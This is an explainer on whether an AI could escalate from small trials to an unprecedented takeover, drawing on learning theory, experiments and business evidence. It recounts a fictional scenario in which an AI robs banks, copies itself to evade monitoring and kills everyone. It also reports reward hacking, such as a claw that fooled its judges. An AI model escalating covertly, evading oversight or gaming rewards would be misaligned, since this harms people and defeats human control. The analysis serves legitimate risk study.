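# Can an AI learn unprecedented high-stakes strategy through small-scale trials?

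## What does the argument about small trials say?

Incremental escalation means learning from a series of attempts, each with somewhat higher stakes or on a larger scale than the last. Many businesses and some criminal careers grow this way. In the debate about risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is a reply to sceptics who doubt that an AI could carry out a dangerous plan that nobody has carried out before, such as taking control of a country's institutions away from people.

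The usual argument for worrying about such plans assumes that AI systems have foresight. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds the argument around advanced systems that plan and have strategic awareness. He later adds, as a separate premise, that some of their unintended power-seeking will grow to a large scale. A sceptic who denies that AI systems plan in the relevant sense can therefore reject the argument near its start. Incremental escalation offers a way around this objection, because an AI that cannot foresee the result of a large act might still work up to it through small ones.

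### Habit and predictive model

A habit is a learned tendency to act in a certain way because it worked before, with no prediction of what the action will cause. A commuter who has driven to the same office for ten years turns left at the lights without thinking, and may do so on a Saturday when she meant to go to the supermarket. If a flood closes her usual road, she can work out that the northern bridge also leads to the office, and take a route she has never driven. To do this she needs a predictive model, which is any means of working out what would happen if she acted in a given way, whether it is in her head or outside it, like a paper map.

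Psychologists make the same distinction. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes habitual or "model-free" learning, in which the learner values an action by its history of reward, and "model-based" learning, in which the learner judges an action by the outcomes it predicts. To tell the two apart, experimenters make the reward less valuable. They let a rat eat its fill of the food at the end of a path, then watch whether it still takes the path. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, heavily trained rats keep following the path, while moderately trained rats adapt. More practice thus made the rats less sensitive to consequences, which weighs against the idea that repetition alone turns into strategy.

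### The sceptic's claim

Agents form habits from actions that were rewarded in the past. An unprecedented plan has no history of reward, so an agent can't rely on habit to carry it out and has to predict what its actions will do. An AI with no predictive model could therefore succeed only by luck. Relying on luck is risky when the stakes are high, because the AI may not get another chance if it fails.

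Sarah Constantin supplied the central premise in *Why I am not an AI doomer* (2023). She wrote that agency "requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions", and that this reasoning has to be causal and cover actions the agent has not taken. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport similarly argued that language models cannot simulate the future. His evidence came from GPT-4, a 2023 model, which failed at stacking blocks. When it had to write a poem whose last line reversed the first, it chose a first line that made no sense backwards. These failures show little about later systems. *Foom & Doom 2* offers a more durable version of the worry. It attributes a language model's skill almost entirely to imitation, meaning that the model produces a given output because people would produce it in similar circumstances. If that is right, the model has nothing to copy when it needs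 a move that no person has ever made.

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gives up much of the position in her 2023 essay and now expects the industry to build real minds sooner or later. She still holds that mastery of the physical world comes only from interacting with it, and that no AI will use papers and manuals alone to invent hardware that works the first time. This is a reason to doubt sudden leaps, and also to expect that an AI with large ambitions would run experiments.

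Another problem with the claim is that we can't tell from an AI's training method whether it has a predictive model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of agents in a simple car-racing game that learned purely from reward, with no model built in, and learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this into a theorem. They considered agents that receive goals made of up to n sub-goals and act to achieve them. Suppose an agent succeeds at every such goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices alone are enough to reconstruct P, the probability that a given action leads from one state of the world to another, with an error of at most

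√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Its first move shows which branch gives the better chance of success, and many such choices together narrow down the probability that an action works. For an action that works half the time and an agent 90% as good as the best, the bound on the error in that estimate is 0.53 with chains of 3 sub-goals, which rules out nothing because the error can't exceed 0.5 anyway. With chains of 101, the bound is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about how the world works.

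The theorem supports the sceptic's claim that pure habit is not enough, because reliable success at long, varied plans requires something equivalent to a predictive model. But it also implies that an AI that learns enough multi-step tasks by trial and error will have acquired such a model, whatever its designers intended. The theorem covers only a fully visible, unchanging world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such a world has no irreversible steps, which are the sceptic's main concern. The theorem also allows an agent to remain ignorant of rare events.

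### The reply, and two objections to it

The reply is that the AI doesn't have to begin with the final act, even though no habit covers that act. It could begin with small-scale trials, meaning attempts whose failure does little harm and leaves the agent able to try again. It then repeats what works on a slightly larger scale. After enough rounds, the act that once had no precedent is only slightly beyond the last thing that succeeded.

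In a modest version of the argument, the AI stretches a habit a little further with each trial. In a bolder version, the trials also give the AI the causal model it lacked, because a trial is an intervention, and interventions separate causes from coincidences. Someone who can only watch trees sway in the wind will struggle to establish whether the wind moves the trees or the trees move the wind. One reader of *Why I am not an AI doomer* argued that practice in video games would easily supply this kind of data, since the player acts and then sees what follows.

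"Slightly larger" conflates stakes with scale. Stakes are the size of the loss if an attempt fails and the difficulty of recovering from it. Scale is how much of the world the attempt affects, in people, machines or money. The two often rise together, but not always. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when people care very little about any small number of decisions, because they can collect data and retrain the system before the damage adds up. He then imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and arrives in tiny pieces. No single decision there is high-stakes, yet things can go badly wrong on the largest scale if people do not understand the pieces. A small-scale action can also be high-stakes. A command that erases a firm's only copy of its records affects a single machine but may put the firm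 out of business. For an AI under supervision, the first theft of any size could be high-stakes too, if discovery means shutdown.

Critics of the reply raise two objections. The first is that practice produces failures that people can see. A bungled theft might act as a warning shot, a limited harmful act that alerts people to a larger danger, though whether people would heed one is disputed. The second is that small settings may not behave like large ones. Systems can show threshold effects, behaviours that appear only above a certain size, and a method that works on one small firm may fail against an entire market. The objections are stronger together, because an AI is likely to learn the least about a large-scale attempt from trials small enough to escape notice.

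### A story about a profit-seeking AI

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, an informal piece of fiction posted online about human-level AI (HLAI), follows the reply almost step by step. (LLMs are large language models.) Its author started from a few technical assumptions and imagined where they might lead. The story is not evidence that any of its steps would work, but it is concrete enough to show where the assumptions come in.

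In an invented example, a company called Magma rewards a language model for making profits in a simplified business simulation, then gives it a real firm to run. The AI is unremarkable at first, but its skills carry over fairly well. The example thus assumes transfer, which is the degree to which what an agent learned in one setting still works in another. It also assumes that nobody is watching closely, although the AI is still in training and has access to the live internet.

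The AI breaks into a small bank to get income and makes more than it had from weeks of ordinary trading. Training strengthens whatever produced the theft, and the AI robs several more small banks, making more money. For this to work, what the AI learned from one bank must carry over to the next, and the banks, the police and Magma's own staff must be quite inattentive between thefts. The story also mentions no failed thefts, although practice usually involves failures.

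Then the AI settles on the same strategy at a much larger scale. Magma's monitoring limits what it can do, so it starts a copy of itself on another company's computers, runs a couple of small tests and attacks banks across the United States. The author again assumes transfer, this time from small banks to a whole national system, and assumes that the computers' owners do not react in time. The AI knows about the monitoring from earlier exercises in finding its own weaknesses, and by this point it reasons its way around the obstacle rather than acting from habit.

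About twenty hours after the first hack, Magma's staff look into some odd activity from the night before. Switching off the original takes them a couple of hours, and persuading the government to act against the copy takes eight more. By then, further copies are running in China, Iran and Europe. The story therefore depends on detection coming a day late. In the following weeks the AI manipulates markets, bargains with governments, builds robots and sets about killing everyone. Robbing banks gives it no practice at any of this. The author explains its success by making the system "substantially smarter" along the way.

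One reader doubted that skills learned in a simulated company would carry over to a real one. Engineers struggle to simulate even a walking robot with six motors well enough for its skills to transfer, and a faithful simulation of a company would have to include most of the world. The same reader thought it very unlikely that a developer would release such a system into the real economy without watching it. The reply in the thread was that language models train on such varied material that they should cope with situations similar to those in their training, that plans are less sensitive to detail than motor control, and that engineers do sometimes leave a training run unattended for a day. The last point is plausible, but it covers only monitoring by the developer, and a bank that had been robbed would also have reason to investigate.

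### Three claims the reply needs

The transfer claim is that lessons from small attempts hold for large ones. Ngo and colleagues say an AI in an unfamiliar setting can go wrong either by becoming incompetent or by staying competent while pursuing something its designers did not intend. Only incompetence would support a sceptic of the transfer claim. Ngo and colleagues expect goals learned in training to extend to larger scales and unprecedented situations, and cite a model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. This example shows transfer across languages, but not whether transfer still occurs when the same task becomes a thousand times bigger.

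The survival claim says that the agent gets through its failures and can continue. The most obvious way this could be false is if the AI is shut down. Less obviously, the victims may close the gap the AI had learned to use, or the developer may retrain the AI so that it no longer acts on what it learned. The AI would then still be running, but its practice would be wasted.

The resemblance claim is that the last step is like the practised ones. This can be false even if skill transfers at every earlier step. Skill at robbing small banks might carry over perfectly to robbing large ones and still be no preparation for holding power against people who are trying to take it back. Writers who stress this point use the term "first critical try" for an attempt that has to succeed the first time. If only the resemblance claim is false, the AI cannot take over but has become very good at robbing banks.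 The sceptic would then be right about takeover but would not have shown that the practice is harmless.

### Four ways an AI could practise

How plausible the three claims are depends on what does the learning, and "the AI practises" can describe at least four different arrangements.

In the most familiar kind of small trial, the developer trains the system, using rewards and penalties to change the network itself. The system easily survives its failures, because the developer wants thousands of them and arranges for it to carry on after each. Some readers quoted in *AI doom highlights* expect strong enough training of this kind to select for creativity and agency by itself. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, another story about a company called Magma, has ordinary training produce a "generally competent creative planner" that can handle novel problems,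 without a series of thefts along the way. The developer can also see failures and penalise them, but Ngo and colleagues say that penalties also teach the system which bad behaviour goes unnoticed. In one experiment they recount, a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, and the human judges rewarded it because it looked like grasping.

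An AI can also learn during use without changes to its network, by writing down what worked and reading the notes next time. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* discusses such systems, which store their goals in ordinary language and update their plans as they go. It presents the readable format as a safety advantage. The format also makes small trials harder to hide, since a supervisor can open or delete the file that records failed attempts.

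Many copies could instead try different things and share the results, as the copies in the bank story do when they report back to the original. Little is lost if a copy gets caught after sending its report, so the survival claim would require only that the lesson survive. However, a thousand copies would also make many more mistakes for people to find.

Finally, the learner may be a person. Someone uses an AI for a small fraud, sees where it went wrong, and tries again with better instructions or a newer model, though the AI may remember nothing. A commenter on *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* found this the most alarming route, with somebody building an agent to test defences and then using it to break them. The sceptic's argument from habit does not apply here, because the person supplies the foresight.

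## How far can trial and error go without foresight?

Trial and error can improve a design that nobody involved understands. The process, known as variation and selection, begins with something that works at least a little. An agent changes a copy of it, tests the copy, keeps whichever version did better and repeats the process. The agent doesn't need to make predictions, and the changes can be random, as long as it can score the results, remember what it tried and return to the old version after a bad change.

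Blind changes become less productive as they go on. If the payoffs of different versions are unrelated, a new try is equally likely to land at any rank among those so far, so its chance of beating all n earlier tries is 1/(n + 1). That is one in 26 after 25 tries and one in 1,001 after 1,000. Real problems are usually easier, because a small change to a good design tends to leave a fairly good design. Psychologists have argued about how much of human technology came from blind changes and how much took understanding, and several teams have tried to settle the question with experiments using a wheel.

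### A wheel that got faster

Maxime Derex and three colleagues published the original experiment in 2019. Students in Lille had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel goes faster if its weights are near the axle, which makes it easier to spin, or if it is top-heavy on the downhill side, which gives it a better start. Every student had five tries and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five.

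The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. Afterwards, the students judged which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47. In a separate set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but speeds rose no faster. Students who inherited a theory about the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one would do, and they understood the effects of imbalance less well than students who inherited no theory.

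A team in Lyon questioned the test of understanding because it offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team argued that students who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have wasted about a third of their responses on that option. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that lacked this option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

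In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) then repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. They dropped the "no difference" option too, but test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test had measured the wrong skill, since people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. The link between theories and speed is hard to interpret, though, because someone who has just built a fast wheel will find it easier to describe one.

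Another objection was that the students had never been searching blindly. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," a critic named Morin said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex addressed this by removing anything participants could understand. They recruited 900 people online. Some adjusted a simulated wheel, others adjusted four unlabelled sliders that followed the wheel's physics, and a last group had sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so that finding a good setting gave no information about the settings near it.

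Even with shuffled sliders, payoffs rose by about 1.3 pence per generation on a scale that ran up to 40 pence, compared with 1.6 pence for sliders that followed the physics. So blind variation with a memory works. But people whose sliders followed the physics earned about 11 pence more per try. Part of that lead was accidental, because beginners tend to set all four sliders alike and a balanced wheel always rolls. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that removed this advantage by rewarding slow wheels and making one weight twice as heavy. The lead shrank to about 4 pence, most of which came from the first three generations.

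The reason it stopped growing matters for high-stakes plans. In the second experiment, the best settings lay among many at which the wheel did not roll at all, so people who correctly worked out where to look also failed more often. A failure earned nothing but did no damage, and the next person could go back to an earlier setting. If a failure had ended the chain, searching near the best settings would have carried the most risk.

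The evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of Hadza hunters, one of the last foraging populations, whose bows are sophisticated even though the makers don't fully understand the mechanics. But the makers do understand some of the mechanics, and they usually survive when a bow breaks in testing.

### Where small steps get stuck

Selection can also stop too early. Suppose an agent faces three yes/no choices, written as 0 for no and 1 for yes. The combination 000 scores 5. Changing any one or two of the choices lowers the score to 4, but changing all three, to 111, raises it to 10. An agent that changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements will try 100, 010 and 001, score 4 each time, and return to 000, however long it practises. A shop that wants to sell by post has the same problem if it needs a catalogue, a warehouse and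 a delivery contract, and each loses money without the other two.

The agent could set every choice at random by coin toss. It would hit 111 once in eight tries on average. This is practical for three choices but impractical for thirty, where the odds are about one in a billion per try. The agent could also accept a loss for a couple of rounds in the hope of something better, but without foresight it has no reason to accept that loss rather than any other.

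Even a very rough model is enough to help. Suppose the agent's model gives only the average payoff for each setting of the first choice, taken over all settings of the others. The average is 4.25 for 0 and 5.5 for 1. No actual combination has either payoff, but an agent that trusts the model will set the first choice to 1 and keep it there. From 100, it can move to 110 without lowering its payoff, and then to 111.

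In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) used computer simulations of agents that searched partly by experience, which looks backward at what has worked, and partly by a mental model, which looks forward. The model had fewer dimensions than the real problem, but it strongly guided the early search and kept later trial and error in useful areas. Switching to a different simplified model also helped, because it drew the agent's attention to parts of the problem it had ignored, though the agent could lose know-how it had built up under the old model. Singell (2025) notes that business strategy researchers have long credited mental models with this power to simplify, but had not explained why models of cause and effect should lead to better strategies than other kinds.

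The trap at 000 means that incremental escalation works only if the intermediate steps are rewarded. In the story about the bank-robbing AI, each theft brought in money, so selection could keep each step. If a plan's parts are worthless until all of them are in place, an agent acting on habit alone would drop the plan after the first part that brought a loss. This supports the sceptic only narrowly, because the simulations suggest that an agent needs just a crude map to get past such a trap, and a system trained on a large share of what people have written has many crude maps.

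### When the reward comes late

So far every try has produced a score straight away, but most plans take longer to show a result. A burglar may spend weeks watching a building before breaking in, and a company hires staff long before it sells anything. If the plan succeeds, the learner has to work out which of the earlier actions helped, a problem computer scientists call credit assignment.

Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, designed a deliberately hard problem. Their simulated organisation faced ten yes/no choices, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations earned a reward. It started from a random combination and could change one choice per period. Each time it found the rewarded combination, it started again from a different one and kept what it had learned, for 100 rounds in all.

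What it learned was a table of values, one for each action in each position. After every move it updated the value of that move:

new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × (reward + 0.9 × value of the best next move).

Suppose the solution earns a reward of 1 and all values start at zero. The first time the organisation finds the solution, the final move gets a value of 0.2 and all earlier moves stay at zero. When the organisation later returns to the position before that final move, the move that led there gets a value of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.036, although it earned no reward itself. On later visits, some of that value passes back to earlier moves, one step at a time. The organisation always picks the move with the highest value, so even 0.036 is enough to determine its choice when the alternatives are at zero.

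After 100 rounds, the organisation needed about 22 periods to find the solution. Without the term that passes credit backwards, it needed about 192, because it only recognised the last step. When Denrell and colleagues gave credit to the last 30 moves at once, performance improved faster at first but levelled off below what one-step credit eventually reached. Most of those 30 moves had been aimless, and the organisation was turning them into routine, which the literature calls superstitious learning.

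The table is much closer to a habit than to the mental model Denrell and colleagues call it, because it records how well things went after an action but does not predict what the action will lead to. If the solution moved to another combination, the organisation would follow the old values to the wrong place. The result counts against the strict form of the sceptic's claim, because an agent can learn a plan of up to ten steps, most of them unrewarded, without predicting anything.

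But the learning could begin only after the first success, which came by luck. It took more than 1,000 periods on average, nearly all spent on random moves that carried no penalty in the simulation. An agent that faced shutdown for a bad move would rarely reach a first success to learn from. What it learned would also be fragile. When Denrell and colleagues replaced some of the organisation's members with newcomers who knew nothing, performance fell, because a chain of actions fails if any step is forgotten.

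Developers run into the same problem when they train language models to act over many steps. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that one common training method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on the final outcome. A good search is penalized if a later blunder ruins the attempt, and a useless step is rewarded if the attempt succeeds. The noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Another method trains a second network to estimate how promising each situation is, which is steadier but learns slowly at first. Jiang and colleagues propose pooling actions that mean the same thing in different words, so that evidence about one counts for the others.

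### Noticing a delayed effect and acting on it

In November 2026, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes of Oro AI, a San Francisco company, published *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, a direct test of whether current models learn from consequences that arrive weeks later. They put 16 models in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning, the model started a fresh conversation with only its own notes, the wholesaler's records and the day's offers from suppliers.

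The simulator hides the effects of bad buying. Empty shelves lose sales, but the sales records contain only what customers bought. A restaurant that gets short deliveries orders less in later weeks, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut its orders by two-thirds. The model can protect a customer by having the firm buy missing goods locally each morning, at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Bansal and colleagues ran six businesses under three conditions: a normal quarter, one in which customers reacted to shortfalls, and one in which the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21. The three conditions looked identical on the first day, so a model could tell them apart only from what happened later. With three repeats per model, this gave 859 valid runs.

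Only three models beat a fixed buying rule on average. People designed the rule, but it works like a habit. It uses the past two weeks' sales to order enough stock to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half, and the method never changes.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Planner that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Script based on wholesalers' practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model | $7,749 |
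| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst model | –$8,667 |

The models' notes were often better than their orders. Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model had written down a forecast of demand. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. Another 323 quarters had customers who reacted to shortfalls. The models linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69 of these quarters, but they also protected every customer within three mornings of writing this down in only 12 of those. The figure of 12 is a little unfair, because some models had protected most customers early on and had less left to change, but stocking so far below their own forecasts is harder to excuse. The researchers also replayed episodes in which a model had noted a need to restock, this time placing the orders that the notes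 called for. This improved the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

These results don't fully support either side of the argument about habit. The models could often predict what would happen but then didn't act on the prediction, so being able to predict outcomes does not guarantee good strategy. One run did show how a small trial can supply causal knowledge by serving as a controlled experiment. Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. By day 10, the exposed customers had cut their orders by about half and the protected ones had not, and the model protected the other four that morning.

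Bansal and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restored an old run to a morning between day 60 and day 85, let the model finish the quarter four times, and rewarded each attempt that made more money than the original run. Every attempt shared the same past and the same random events, so any difference in profit came from the choices made after that morning. This makes credit assignment much easier, but it depends on returning to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a real business.

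The trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter on a business it had not seen, down from 5.8 before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the difference had a standard error of $1,133 and could be due to chance. Training made the model more consistent, but it recognised hidden demand in its written reasoning about as often as before, 85.6% of the time compared with 84.7%.

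Copying past actions did much worse. The researchers trained a related model on 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs. It crashed or otherwise stopped early in 17 of 24 tests and never beat the original run. One likely reason is that the records left out the reasoning behind the actions.

### When checking is exact and cheap

Trial and error has gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an attempt within seconds or minutes. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier programs from an archive, along with their scores, and the model generates changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new program, then adds the promising ones to the archive for later rounds.

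Two features help AlphaEvolve escape traps like the one at 000. Its archive holds varied programs as well as the top scorers, so a program with a mediocre score can survive long enough to have better descendants. Its language model can also rewrite several parts of a program at once. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Results got worse when the researchers switched off the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model. The method relies on the language model's extensive knowledge of code as well as on selection, so it's a poor example of search without foresight.

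Later systems kept the loop but made it more efficient or applied it more widely. *ShinkaEvolve*, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), discards near-copies before testing them, and it needed only about 150 candidates to find a record packing of 26 circles in a square. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They also had to write their scoring programs carefully, because the search would exploit any loophole that gave a high score without a real solution.

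Exact checking removes most of what makes trial and error hard elsewhere. A failed program uses some computing time but changes nothing else. Each program is scored immediately, so the search doesn't have to work out which earlier step led to a delayed result, and no false success enters the archive to mislead later rounds. A search can therefore tolerate millions of failures for one success, and that success can be something no person had thought of. This is evidence against the idea that AI can only reproduce moves people have already made.

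The furthest result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to take its correctness on trust, however it was found. The search was not blind, since Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

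No program can check in seconds whether a plan to seize power would work, and a failed attempt changes the conditions for the next one. Parts of a plan may still be checkable. For example, code meant to break into a computer system can be tested on a copy of that system. An AI could get very good at those parts by trial and error and remain untested on the rest.

### Practice as a source of foresight

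The wheel experiment and the table of values both show success without prediction. The theorem of Richens and colleagues limits how far this can go, because it shows that an agent which reliably achieves long and varied goals must have a predictive model that its choices reveal. The theorem doesn't apply to a chain of students with a single wheel, who have one goal and get their score at once, and they can improve the wheel without understanding it. Denrell's organisation also has only one goal. But if an agent has hundreds of different goals in the same world, learning a separate habit for each soon becomes impractical, while a single model of what leads to what would serve them all.

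The theorem applies even if practice makes an AI only moderately good, as long as it is moderately good across enough goals. For example, with chains of 101 sub-goals, an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one still reveals the probability of a fifty-fifty event to within 0.1.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action leads to disaster once in a thousand times. For an agent 90% as good as the best, again with chains of 101 sub-goals, the bound on the error is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the disaster. Such an agent could model everyday events extremely well and still believe that the disaster never happens. More practice would correct the mistake only if the agent went through the disaster, or something close to it, and could carry on afterwards.

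## How have businesses, criminals and militaries learned from small trials?

People, too, can learn from a failure only if they can try again. A shop can change an unpopular window display the next week, but a burglar who trips an alarm may spend the next few years in prison. The reply to the sceptic treats businesses, criminals and militaries as examples of the same process, but their failures differ a lot in how common they are, who sees them and what happens next.

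### Most online experiments fail

Internet companies usually run small trials as A/B tests. The company shows a new version of a page to some randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest, then compares how many in each group click or buy. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects rough estimates of how often the new version is really better. Most changes don't help, even though the people who propose them know their product well.

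| Where the tests took place | Ideas that help | False wins, large test | False wins, small test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The last two columns give the share of apparent improvements that are due to luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. Tests with enough users detect 80 of the good ones. Each useless idea has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so about 22 of the other 900 also pass, and 22% of the ideas that pass are useless. If the tests have too few users and detect only 20 of the good ideas, more than half of the ideas that pass are useless. A company that kept them all would then carry mostly useless changes into its next trial.

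The number of users needed for each version is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. On a page where 3.7% of visitors buy something, detecting a 10% improvement in that rate takes about 42,000 visitors per version. Detecting a 5% improvement takes four times as many. Kohavi and colleagues found a website advertising a 337% improvement from a test with about 80 visitors per version.

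In 2023, the marketing researchers Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55% in a test covering 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the test on three commercial websites with roughly two to three million users each. They measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of which they could distinguish from chance.

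Real gains are usually small too. Kohavi and colleagues mention 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results over a year and a half, which together produced a 6% increase in the share of visitors who book. Such gains tend to hold when the company shows the new version to everyone, because the people in the test were a random sample of the same users. A/B testing is therefore a weak precedent for incremental escalation, in which each attempt takes place under less familiar conditions.

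Outsiders rarely notice the failures. A user who sees a worse page for two weeks can't tell that someone else saw a better one. In 2014, Facebook researchers published the results of an experiment in which they had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study their emotions. The public found out only because of that publication, and there was an outcry. The company apologised for how it had communicated the study and tightened its internal review, but continued to experiment.

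### Start-ups that test

Testing could matter more to a young company, which can still change its whole business. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) tracked 35,918 technology start-ups weekly from April 2015 to July 2018. Firms with A/B testing software had 280% more page views than those without it. Most of this gap arose because stronger firms were more likely to adopt the software. When the researchers compared each firm with its own past, the gap fell to 46%. It fell to about 12% once they allowed for other web software the firm had added, and to 8.5% once they also allowed for its existing growth trend.

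The published version of the paper, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), puts the improvement at 30% to 100% after a year of use. This range is so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Firms also weren't randomly assigned to start testing, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, such as a better manager hired in the same month.

Both versions found that testing helped firms fail faster as well as grow. In the 2019 analysis, testing raised the chance of a week with more than 100,000 page views by 1.4 percentage points and the chance of a week with none by 0.7 points. The failures were concentrated among younger firms. A founder whose site has no visitors has lost time and investors' money, but she is usually legally free to start another company. Investors see the failure and may even count it as experience.

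### Founders with a theory

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the sceptic's distinction between habit and foresight. It reports four randomised trials in Milan, Turin and London with 759 firms, most of them start-ups. All the founders attended the same number of classes and learned the same techniques, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests. Half also learned to write down a theory of why their business would create value, derive predictions from it and design tests that could prove those predictions wrong. The others used the techniques however they liked.

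One London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers didn't care about technical details and just wanted a particular problem solved. If so, an advertisement should name the problem instead of the product. He began advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and they sold much better than the cards he still advertised as ordinary products. Trial and error might have led him to the same advertisement, but because he had a theory, he also knew what to try with the rest of his stock.

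Founders who learned to use theories were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up on their project during the study, and on average they stopped 2.7 weeks sooner. They were more likely to make exactly one radical change to their product or target customers, and less likely to make more than two. They also earned about €7,000 more on average, but this figure is fragile because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and the difference was statistically clear in only one of the four trials when each was analysed separately. Nobody knows what the abandoned businesses would have earned, so it is also hard to judge whether the founders who quit were right to do so.

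The researchers' first, small trial partly misled them. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, which studied 116 Italian start-ups, reported that the training made founders more likely to change direction and no more likely to drop out. In the larger sample, both groups changed direction about the same number of times on average, and the training's clearest effect was on whether founders quit.

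A theory can also hurt performance at first. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli, 2024) found that founders with a settled strategy gained from the training even in the short term, while those still working out their strategy became less certain and did worse for a while. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues) reports a trial in Tanzania in which entrepreneurs who learned to combine a theory with evidence did better than those who learned to use evidence alone.

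These trials favour the bolder reply to the sceptic, in which small attempts inform a causal model. A theory makes each attempt more informative, so the founder needs fewer of them. That saved these founders a few weeks, but it would help much more if someone couldn't risk many visible failures.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Criminals have to practise without permission. Most of what historians know about their practice comes from groups that got caught, so the record probably makes discovery during practice seem more common than it was. It also leaves out groups that gave up after their first failure.

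Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult led by Shoko Asahara, practised for about five years. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied the cult's development of biological and chemical weapons and its attacks, including those before the one that made it famous. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they relied heavily on interviews with former leading members, some on death row.

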